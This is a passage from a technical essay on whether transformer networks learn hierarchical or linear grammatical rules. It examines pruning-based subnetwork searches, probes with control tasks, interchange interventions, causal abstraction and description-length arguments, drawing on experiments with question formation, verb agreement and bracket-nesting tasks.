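If ambiguous training data keeps both rules in the network, removing the ambiguity should leave only one. Ahuja and colleagues trained new networks on the 100,000 ambiguous examples plus 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. These networks generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and Train\Gen-prune no longer found a linear subnetwork. Across 128 combinations of learning rate, penalty and number of pruning steps, the lowest generalisation accuracy after pruning was 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four auxiliaries.

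They also tried the reverse, adding 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule. The full network settled at 0% on the generalisation set, and Gen-prune failed to find a subnetwork that was perfect on both test sets. Later in training it found some with higher generalisation accuracy, but their in-distribution accuracy was very low. Gates can evidently raise a test score by damaging the network. A high generalisation score is therefore good evidence of a rule only if the subnetwork can still do the original task.

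Together, the two experiments support the idea that ambiguous data cause the rules to coexist. The failure to find a linear subnetwork would be weaker evidence if Train\Gen-prune used the enlarged training set, because one part of its objective would have rewarded choosing the main auxiliary on the added examples while the other part penalised it on similar test sentences. Pruning with only the original ambiguous examples would avoid this conflict.

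### The one-head puzzle

Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same results as those with 8, but networks with one head per layer did not. On average over five seeds, neither Gen-prune nor Train\Gen-prune found the subnetwork it was meant to find in the one-head networks. Yet the full one-head networks averaged about 70% accuracy on the generalisation set, compared with 60% for those with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this.

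One possible reason is that the method has too few gates. A six-layer network with one head per layer has six gates and only 64 possible subnetworks, whereas 48 gates allow about 280 trillion. If a single head contributes to both rules, no setting of its gate can separate them. The rules might still coexist within heads or in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately and have no gates.

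This doesn't fully explain why Gen-prune failed. If any of the one-head networks generalised perfectly, leaving all six gates open would have given a perfect hierarchical subnetwork. For such a network, the failure must have come from the penalty on open gates or from the search itself. Scores for each seed would help identify any such networks. Each network has only 64 subnetworks, so it would be easy to test them all.

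### Did pruning find the rules or select them?

Gen-prune uses examples that give the right answer to the question being tested, so it could have assembled a rule that no part of the network was following before. Suppose one head slightly raises the probability of auxiliaries late in the sentence, another lowers the probability of those just after "who", and many others have various other effects. Pruning the others would leave a combination that often picks the main auxiliary, even though the two remaining heads had never worked as a unit.

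Ahuja and colleagues addressed this by pruning networks with random weights, and all three methods failed. Pruning random networks doesn't always fail so completely. When Cao and colleagues used pruning to look for grammatical skills in BERT, it scored 86.9% on identifying grammatical relations between words, and still scored 39.8% with all its weights randomised. For labelling parts of speech, the scores were 93.4% and 71.5%. Some of the random models' success must have come from a classifier that Cao and colleagues trained along with the gates. Ahuja and colleagues did not need such a classifier.

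The random-network control shows that gates can't create a rule from random weights, but a trained network gives them much better material to select from. Saved copies from early in training are therefore a more useful control. Between 6,000 and 9,000 steps, the network contained a subnetwork that performed the training task perfectly, but Gen-prune could not yet extract MOVE-MAIN. Networks trained on linear-only examples are a similar control. In both cases, the network had learned to form questions, but the gates still could not produce the hierarchical rule.

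Train\Gen-prune raises a different worry, because pruning can reverse a network's preferences by accident. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the neurons in GPT-2, selected by the size of their weights. The model's accuracy at choosing between two names fell to 17.7%, far below chance. All 26 heads known to be involved in the task were still in place, but some of them now favoured the wrong name. This isn't good evidence that GPT-2 had contained a rule for choosing the wrong name. The linear subnetwork is harder to dismiss as an accident of pruning, because it was perfect on in-distribution sentences and 128 attempts failed to produce anything similar in networks trained on unambiguous data.

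I think the network's heads contain what each rule requires, but a matching subnetwork can't show whether the full network uses them the way the subnetwork does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible subnetwork. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. If even a network that small has no unique explanation, finding one subnetwork that follows MOVE-MAIN is weak evidence about how a network with 48 heads chooses its auxiliary.

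### Rivals or building blocks?

The two subnetworks may also be less separate than "competition" suggests. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often answer correctly by checking whether the sentences share many words, but this shortcut fails on pairs like "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". As in the grammar experiments, accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, while accuracy on these harder pairs rose much later.

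Bhaskar and colleagues trained their gates only to imitate the full model's predictions. Twelve pruning runs, each removing half of the components, produced subnetworks that were all within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary examples. On one type of hard example, however, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, and different subnetworks did well on different types. So a single network can contain parts that generalise differently, and pruning can find them without selecting for performance on the hard examples.

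Bhaskar and colleagues found that nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that had lost 70% of their components and relied entirely on the shortcut. Heads chosen at random would have had almost no overlap, and if the shortcut and the better solution were competing, they should use mostly different heads. The same nine were present before the model began to generalise, and four of them mostly linked words that occurred in both sentences. The number of components needed to match the full model on hard examples also grew as generalisation improved, whereas it should have shrunk if the model had been switching to a simpler, competing solution.

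The researchers then removed three of these nine heads from the full model. Accuracy on pairs with swapped subjects and objects fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The better solution evidently depended on heads that the shortcut also used. Results for RoBERTa, a similar model, agreed. Results for GPT-2 were less clear, because its smaller subnetworks did better on average than its larger ones on the hard examples tested.

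Ahuja and colleagues' network seems to work differently, since switching off attention heads raised its generalisation accuracy from 30% to 100%. Some of those heads must have been suppressing the hierarchical answer. But the linear and hierarchical subnetworks could still share heads, such as those that locate the auxiliaries. Ahuja and colleagues show which heads each method kept but do not measure the overlap. Comparing the overlap with chance, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, would show whether MOVE-MAIN replaced MOVE-FIRST or was partly built from it.

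### "The rule the network learned"

After 9,000 steps, the full network chose the correct auxiliary for 5% of the test sentences, while some of its heads could do so for all of them. The network had learned MOVE-MAIN in the sense that it contained the parts needed to apply the rule, but not in the sense that the rule determined its answers. A generalisation score measures learning only in the second sense, and "the rule the network learned" is best kept for that sense, because people normally use the whole network.

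A network may not settle on a single rule. Qin and colleagues trained language models from 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures and measured generalisation accuracy every 2,000 steps. In some runs it settled at 100% or 0%, as expected if the network had learned MOVE-MAIN or MOVE-FIRST respectively. In others it kept rising and falling while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect, so the rule these networks appear to follow depends on when training stops.

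Variety in the training data also mattered. When the copied statements with a relative clause on the subject had fewer than five sentence structures, training was stable but the networks did not consistently follow either rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50 it reliably led to the hierarchical rule. No one has yet used pruning to compare these groups. Pruning could show whether a run that settles at 100% accuracy still contains a linear subnetwork, as the persistence of both subnetworks in Ahuja and colleagues' models suggests.

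In other tasks, the alternative solutions occur mainly in different networks. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, 2026). All the networks learned the task, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, some still sorted perfectly and others failed almost completely. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort longer lists. The starting weights determined which solution a network learned.

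This test has an advantage over Gen-prune because Gatmiry and colleagues removed one fixed component, without training gates towards a desired answer. If a network's answers change when a component is removed, the network was using it. But in most of the networks that needed both layers, the first attention layer alone was enough when the next number in sorted order was only one higher. A network can therefore use different parts for different inputs, which is another way of having no single rule.

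### What to look for in the seq2seq network

Ahuja and colleagues also pruned their tense-reinflection language models. The loss covered the whole output sentence, and maximising it made training unstable. To find a linear subnetwork, they instead rewrote 1% of the generalisation set so that each main verb agreed with the nearest noun, and trained the gates on those sentences. Again they found a linear and a hierarchical subnetwork that coexisted throughout training. But they identified the hierarchical subnetwork by main-verb accuracy, so it could have been following AGREE-FIRST. The loss also penalised errors on the other verbs, but main-verb accuracy does not measure whether the subnetwork got those right.

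For the same reason, applying this procedure to the seq2seq network would not explain its high score. The search needs three sets of gates instead of two, one for each agreement rule. Each set should be trained to produce its rule's output for sentences like "my zebra that the yaks saw swam", where all three rules give different verbs. Each subnetwork should then be tested on sentence types that the gates were not trained on, and scored on every verb.

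The controls would also have to be stricter. A standard encoder-decoder with six layers on each side and eight heads per attention block has 144 heads, because each decoder layer attends separately to the input and to the output so far. That is three times as many gates as in the question-formation models, so pruning would have more ways to assemble a rule. A useful control would be a seq2seq network trained on extra examples that contradict AGREE-FIRST. If pruning could find an AGREE-FIRST subnetwork there too, finding one in the original network would be little evidence that the network had learned that rule.

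Work on another seq2seq task shows why a high-scoring subnetwork needs further examination. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained encoder-decoder transformers to translate English into Japanese. In training, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects. The generalisation set included sentences like "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where the phrase modifies an indirect object. The full network translated 47.0% of these correctly. Pruning with part of the generalisation set produced a subnetwork that reached 91.4% on the rest.

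Kumon and Yanaka then erased information about phrase boundaries from the subnetwork's internal vectors, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases modifying indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, although a network applying the intended rule should have failed completely. They concluded that the subnetwork relied partly on a solution that did not use this structure, and that it had learned this solution early in training. Their gates acted on individual weights, which allow far more combinations than heads, so the search may have had more opportunity to exploit such a solution.

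Suppose the full reinflection network writes "my zebra that the yaks sees swims", as AGREE-FIRST requires, and pruning finds subnetworks for both AGREE-FIRST and AGREE-SUBJECT. The most direct check would be to remove from the full network the heads that only the AGREE-FIRST subnetwork needs. If "sees" changed to "see" while "swims" stayed the same, the full network would have contained a mechanism for the hierarchical rule, AGREE-SUBJECT, but the AGREE-FIRST shortcut was overriding it. If both verbs became unreliable, the full network had probably been using only the shortcut.

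## Can a network's internals tell us which rule it follows?

Removing a head tests whether a network uses it. Researchers can also test whether a structure is readable from the network's vectors or attention, as Ahuja and colleagues tried to do for word categories with their probe. They can also test whether it predicts how the network will treat new inputs, which is what Murty and colleagues wanted the tree score to do. A structure can be readable and predictive even if the network would give the same answers without it. The clearest examples come from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, who trained hundreds of networks and compared their internal structures with their behaviour.

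### Brackets that fit two rules

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit every training example. EQUAL-COUNT accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. NESTED also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". The test set had 1,000 strings like "())(", which EQUAL-COUNT accepts and NESTED rejects. A network's score is the percentage of these strings it rejects.

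The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, which pushes a network towards smaller weights during training, and trained each combination 15 times with different initial weights and data orders. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution strings. On the test strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as EQUAL-COUNT requires. Only 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and three rejected them all.

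Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed a different rule, FIRST-SYMBOL, which accepts a string if it starts with an opening bracket. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket. That score could be mistaken for a half-learned version of NESTED.

The networks cannot have relied on FIRST-SYMBOL for familiar strings, because it accepts half of those they should reject and would have scored only about 75%. They applied it only out of distribution. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from early in training and later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. Other one-layer networks seem to have followed FIRST-SYMBOL at some stage of training, but none trained with weight decay still followed it at the end.

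This matters for tense reinflection. Finding training sentences that AGREE-FIRST gets wrong would not rule the shortcut out, because a network could get those sentences right and still fall back on AGREE-FIRST for the unfamiliar combinations of nouns in the generalisation set.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

The bracket networks give their verdict at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined how much attention each head paid from that marker to each bracket. They call a bracket a violation if, at that point, the string has had more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(", the third bracket is a violation:

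| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation? | no | no | yes | no |

A head tracks violations in a string if its attention separates the violations cleanly from the other brackets, whichever group gets more. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all the hierarchical heads they found were of two types:

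- **Violation-detecting heads** attend more to the violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend more to the violations if the last bracket is one, and otherwise to the other brackets.

Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type. No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned NESTED.

Li and colleagues identified these heads using only in-distribution strings, then checked whether the heads predicted behaviour on the test strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50%, and 68% of those scoring above 50% had such a head. A score of 50% is a lenient standard for following NESTED, as the FIRST-SYMBOL networks show.

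A stricter check measured how well each predictor could pick out the networks whose answers clustered around NESTED. The table shows how often each predictor ranked a randomly chosen NESTED network above a randomly chosen other one, where guessing would give 0.50. For the last column, the predictor was fitted without any networks that had the same depth and weight decay as those it ranked.

| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unseen training settings |
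|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, looking up how the network had been trained worked better than examining its internals. The internals became useful when the settings were new. But simple statistics that make no reference to nesting, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, did at least as well as the hierarchical heads. The predictions are therefore weak evidence that the networks apply NESTED by tracking violations.

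### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

To test that directly, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. If the networks applied NESTED by tracking violations, their test scores should have fallen. Scores did fall in networks whose heads detected violations on the test strings, but they rose in networks whose heads were sign-matching on those strings. Changing one head at a time produced a weaker version of the same pattern. Although networks with sign-matching heads were more likely than others to follow NESTED, these heads were making them follow it less often.

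One possible reason is that every test string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head then attends to the harmless brackets and away from the ones that show bad nesting. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning NESTED or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

The contrast disappeared when the researchers grouped the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions. With this grouping, test scores tended to fall for both types of head. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the test strings.

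Making all the heads attend equally lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Equal attention is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, which is all the in-distribution strings require. The effects on in-distribution and out-of-distribution strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Removing heads and testing only on in-distribution strings would therefore have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

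### The question-formation models

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models trained on question formation using Qin and colleagues' procedure. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. The researchers searched the first three layers for attention heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the model begins the question. They counted a head if it gave that auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences.

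Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. About 76% of those 59 favoured MOVE-MAIN on the generalisation set, and 85% of the models that favoured MOVE-MAIN had the head. Therefore, about 53 of the 79 models, or 67%, favoured MOVE-MAIN. Finding the head raises the probability that a model favours MOVE-MAIN only from 67% to 76%, while not finding it lowers that probability to about 40%.

Disabling these heads changed the average generalisation score by less than one percentage point, and every model remained perfect in distribution. The heads helped predict which rule a model followed, but the models did not need them to apply it. The models may still have used these heads before they were disabled, because other heads could have taken over afterwards.

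Li and colleagues call these heads "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", but the measurement does not fully justify the name, because the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every in-distribution question. A head that attends to "does" in "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" may be finding either the main auxiliary or the first one. Distinguishing the two requires a sentence like "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the main auxiliary comes second.

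A similar study could establish what a low tree score means for reinflection. Researchers could train a hundred seq2seq networks from different seeds, score both verbs in sentences like "my zebra that the yaks saw swam", and check whether the networks with low tree scores tended to follow AGREE-FIRST. This would work only if the networks did not all learn the same rule.

### What a probe can learn by itself

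A probe may succeed because it found information available in the network, or because it learned the task during its own training. To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes also training the probe on a control task. Each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "walrus" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random and played no part in the network's training, a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

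Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech categories:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have learned almost any labelling. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

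A control task would severely test the reinflection probes, which scored 99% on the language model and 50% on the seq2seq network. The vocabulary has only about 75 words and each vector contains 512 numbers, so a linear classifier can assign almost any labels to 75 distinct word vectors. This is harder when a word's vector varies between sentences, but the language model's probe might still score nearly as well on random labels. For the seq2seq network, the control would help to show whether the probe failed because the words were hard to identify from its vectors.

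A probe can score highly on a control task without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, even though another test suggested that it learned very little by itself. The study questions the assumption that random labels have no connection with the network's vectors. If the vectors make each word easy to identify, they supply most of what a probe needs to look up that word's label.

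Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to other confounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal vector from one run of a language model into another will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

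This control would not help with a probe trained to find the subject in the reinflection sentences. If the subject is always the second word, every vector from the second position has the label "subject", and shuffling identical labels changes nothing. The probe could be detecting subjects or second words, and we could not tell which from these sentences alone.

### From readable to used

Even a selective probe shows only that a property is readable. To find out whether the network uses the property, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) did this with BERT, which predicts missing words. BERT had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy".

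Hao and Linzen first trained linear probes to distinguish singular from plural subjects. The probes' weights gave them a set of directions $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ in the space of BERT's vectors. They then changed each vector $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ measures how far $h$ extends in direction $b_j$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases the information in these directions, and setting it to 2 reverses it. A value of 3, for example, becomes 0 or −3.

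The effect was strongest with eight directions and $\alpha = 5$. When Hao and Linzen changed the vectors of all the words at layer 8, the share of verbs BERT got right fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. If BERT had merely lost the information about grammatical number, it would have got about half of them right, so the change must have made singular subjects look plural and plural ones singular. Changing the vectors of words other than nouns and verbs in the same directions did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, so the directions seem to encode little besides number.

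The location of the change also mattered. Changing only the subject's vector at layer 8 left 57.5% of the verbs correct. Some sentences had a second clue to the subject's number, such as "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", and in these BERT had spread the information over several words. By the last layer, the vector that mattered was the one at the missing verb. If a change at one place has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property. Hao and Linzen say their method can never prove that a network doesn't use a property.

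Their experiment is good evidence that BERT uses a readable number feature. However, it does not establish whether the feature represents the number of the subject or of the first noun, because "author" is both in these example sentences. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used sentences with the same limitation, such as "The skater that the officers love is happy".

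### Swapping the number of one noun

Changing vectors by formula is also somewhat risky, because the result may be unlike anything the network normally produces. With $\alpha = 5$, for example, a value of 3 becomes −12. Interchange interventions reduce this risk by copying a value from another sentence. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define them as fixing part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input.

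Suppose a reinflection network correctly turns "my zebra by the newt swam" into "my zebra by the newt swims". An interchange intervention could test which noun determines the verb:

1. Run the network on "my zebras by the newt swam" and save the vector for "zebras" at some layer.
2. Run it on "my zebra by the newt swam" and, at the same layer, replace the vector for "zebra" with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual and see whether the main verb changes from "swims" to "swim".
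4. Do the same for the other noun, taking the vector for "newts" from "my zebra by the newts swam".

If the verb changes in step 3 but not in step 4, the network is taking the verb's number from "zebra", and AGREE-RECENT is wrong.

By the time the network writes the verb, it has already written "my zebra by the newt" and could take the number from that output. The experimenter would need to make the same swap there too, or supply "my zebras by the newt" as the output so far. The number might also have spread to other words by that layer, as it did in BERT, so a swap at one layer and one position would not be enough.

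Copying a whole vector may also transfer more than number. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and others, is meant to isolate the relevant part. It learns a rotation of the vectors after which a few coordinates hold the property of interest, and swaps only those. Researchers usually measure success by interchange-intervention accuracy. For each swap, they make the same change to the corresponding variable in a proposed algorithm and work out what it would produce. The accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network produces the same answer.

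If the network and the algorithm respond the same way to every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler account of the same causes and effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a foundation for studying networks' internal mechanisms and a safeguard against "just-so" stories.

### Causal tests need discriminating sentences too

The four steps above can rule out AGREE-RECENT, but they can't distinguish AGREE-SUBJECT from AGREE-FIRST. "Zebra" is both the subject and the first noun, so under both rules the verb changes in step 3 and stays the same in step 4.

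Using more sentences of this kind doesn't help distinguish the two rules. Let $S(x)$ be the number of the main verb's subject in sentence $x$, and $F(x)$ the number of its first noun. If an experimenter copies the relevant value from sentence $x'$ into sentence $x$, AGREE-SUBJECT predicts a main verb with number $S(x')$, while AGREE-FIRST predicts one with number $F(x')$. When the first noun is always the subject, $S(x') = F(x')$ for every sentence, so both rules get the same interchange-intervention accuracy.

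Only AGREE-SUBJECT needs the location of the subject, but copying that location from one sentence to another has no effect because the subject is the first noun in every sentence.

A sentence with an object-type relative clause solves the problem. In "my zebra that the yak saw swam", both nouns are singular, so before any swap all three rules give "sees" and "swims". The table shows what each rule predicts after a swap, with changed verbs in bold:

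| Swap | AGREE-SUBJECT | AGREE-FIRST | AGREE-RECENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "zebra" becomes plural | sees, **swim** | **see**, **swim** | sees, swims |
| "yak" becomes plural | **see**, swims | sees, swims | **see**, **swim** |

Either swap separates all three rules, as long as the experimenter looks at both verbs.

However, an ordinary test would do this just as well. At the bottom of the network, before the network combines information across words, replacing the vector for "zebra" with the one for "zebras" is the same as changing the word in the input. We can therefore find out which rule the network follows by giving it "my zebras that the yak saw swam" and reading the answer. Interchange interventions at higher layers also show how the network reaches that answer, such as where it stores grammatical number and whether both verbs depend on the same vector.

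The choice of sentences also affects what a researcher can say a vector represents. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a vector to represent a property: the vector must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the vector must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose a network responds to "near the yaks my zebra by the newt swam" with "swim". If the vector represents the subject's number, the network has misrepresented "zebra" as plural, but if it represents the first noun's number, the network has represented "yaks" correctly and applied the wrong rule. This case can't arise in sentences that begin with their subject, so they give little reason to prefer one description to the other.

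### Can more than one explanation pass?

Discriminating sentences can eliminate rules that give wrong outputs, but it is less clear whether interventions can single out one account of how a network produces the right ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions can't do this without further assumptions. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear transformations such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible transformation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is, under fairly mild conditions, a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

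Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. They tested Pythia language models on a task in which the model reads about two people and has to name the one who receives something. With a flexible non-linear transformation, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With linear transformations, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and rose roughly in step with the model's ability. The linear restriction therefore made the test informative, but there is no general guarantee that networks encode everything linearly.

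The theorem applies only to algorithms whose outputs match the network's. If a seq2seq network gets every main verb in the generalisation set right, a sufficiently flexible transformation could make both AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-FIRST fit its main verbs perfectly. If the test includes both verbs in "my zebra that the yaks saw swam", at most one of the two rules can match the network's answers. In the random models, however, a flexible transformation produced the right answers after swaps even though the networks' ordinary answers were wrong. Any report of high interchange-intervention accuracy should therefore also give the network's ordinary accuracy.

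Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They hold that a network implements, at least in a minimal sense, any algorithm that lets us control it in this way. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that contrived transformations are unlikely to support such predictions. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee that a transformation learned from some inputs will work on others. A useful check for reinflection would therefore be to learn the transformation on sentences with prepositional phrases and test it on sentences with relative clauses.

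Méloux and colleagues found that many different explanations of a tiny network can meet strict criteria. In a network that computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true, 85 subnetworks reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. When the researchers instead started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

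Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who wants an explanation only for prediction or control. It also matters less for choosing between agreement rules than one might conclude from the numbers. Two explanations that place AGREE-SUBJECT in different heads describe different mechanisms for the same rule.

### Identical predictions from different mechanisms

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) considers networks that behave identically on every input. Their task is to add two numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ and give the remainder after dividing by $p$. With $p = 5$, 4 + 3 gives 2. One network might store a separate answer for each pair of numbers, as in a lookup table, while another applies a single rule to all pairs. Even if both assign the same probabilities to every answer, changing one table entry affects only one sum, while changing the shared rule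 affects them all.

Lžičař measures this difference by counting the independent ways that small changes to the mechanism can change the predictions. For each sum, the network scores each of the $p$ possible answers. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, which leaves $p - 1$ independent changes. The lookup table allows these separately for each of the $p^2$ pairs, so its total is $p^2(p-1)$. The shared rule applies one set of changes to every pair, so its total is $p - 1$. With $p = 5$, the totals are 100 and 4.

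A researcher cannot tell from the count which mechanism a trained network has, because the count depends on which changes to the weights the researcher allows. For the same trained network, Lžičař got a count of 100 when all the weights could vary freely and 4 when only changes consistent with the shared rule were allowed. Networks with random weights gave the same counts. Evidence for one mechanism over the other has to come from another source, such as the network's architecture or its response to interventions.

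Interventions helped identify the mechanism in one of Lžičař's experiments, which used transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct mechanism was known. The correct description predicted the effects of an intervention almost perfectly at intermediate stages of the computation, and better than the alternatives did. However, 500 randomly chosen descriptions did as well as the correct one at the final output.

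A reinflection network could also follow AGREE-SUBJECT in more than one way. One network might use a single number feature for every noun, while another might store the right verb form separately for each noun. If both gave the same output for every sentence, no behavioural test could tell them apart, though some people would hesitate to say that the second had learned a rule at all. AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-FIRST are easier to tell apart because they give different outputs for some sentences, so deciding between them doesn't require finding a unique mechanism.

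### Comparing networks without naming the rule

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method for testing whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either works. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how easily a linear transformation turns one network's vectors into another's. The pair scores 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, and 1 if the variants are no closer than the other network is.

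Sun and Toneva tested the method on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm. On the task of naming a recipient, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different mechanisms for this task.

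The method could help with the seq2seq network that scored well on reinflection. Researchers could train some reference networks on data that fit only AGREE-SUBJECT and others on data that fit only AGREE-FIRST, such as "my zebra that the yaks sees swims". They could check both verbs to confirm that each reference network had learned its rule, then compare the original network with each group. All the networks should have the same architecture and size.

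A high score with only one group would be good evidence that the original network works the same way as the networks in that group. A low score would be harder to interpret, because networks can follow the same rule by different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva's sorting algorithms all gave nearly the same answers, yet their average score was below one half. Comparing the reference networks within each group would show how low the score can fall when the rule stays the same.

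## Why might predicting every token favour the hierarchical rule?

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling favours the hierarchical rule because that rule is part of a simpler description of whole sentences. AGREE-RECENT is simpler for choosing a single verb, since it uses only the last noun. But a language model also has to predict which determiners, nouns, prepositions and clauses can follow one another. A grammar with phrases may cover all of this more compactly than a separate word-order rule for each dependency. Once a network represents phrases, finding a verb's subject adds little complexity. Seq2seq training has no loss on the input, so representing phrases does less to reduce the training loss.

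Suppose, using invented numbers, that describing the input sentences takes 100 bits with phrases and 150 bits with word order alone. AGREE-SUBJECT takes another 5 bits once the phrases are available. AGREE-FIRST takes 10 bits and doesn't need phrases.

| Description | Bits needed for language modelling | Bits needed for seq2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases, then AGREE-SUBJECT | 105 | 105 |
| Phrases, then AGREE-FIRST | 110 | – |
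| Word order only, then AGREE-FIRST | 160 | 10 |

A seq2seq description can leave out the input unless the verb rule depends on it, so the description with AGREE-FIRST is far shorter under that objective. Under language modelling, the shortest description includes AGREE-SUBJECT, but it is only 5 bits shorter than the one in the second row. A network could build phrases to predict the input without using them to choose a verb.

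### Two kinds of grammar

To replace invented numbers with real ones, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars for simple agreement, the task in which a network trains on single present-tense sentences. They compared the grammars with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\, p(G).$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $G$ is a grammar. The prior $p(G)$ is higher for smaller grammars, the likelihood $p(D \mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit the data more closely, and the posterior $p(G \mid D)$ combines the two. The framework comes from Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier, who used it in 2011 to argue that an ideal learner could infer phrase structure from speech to children.

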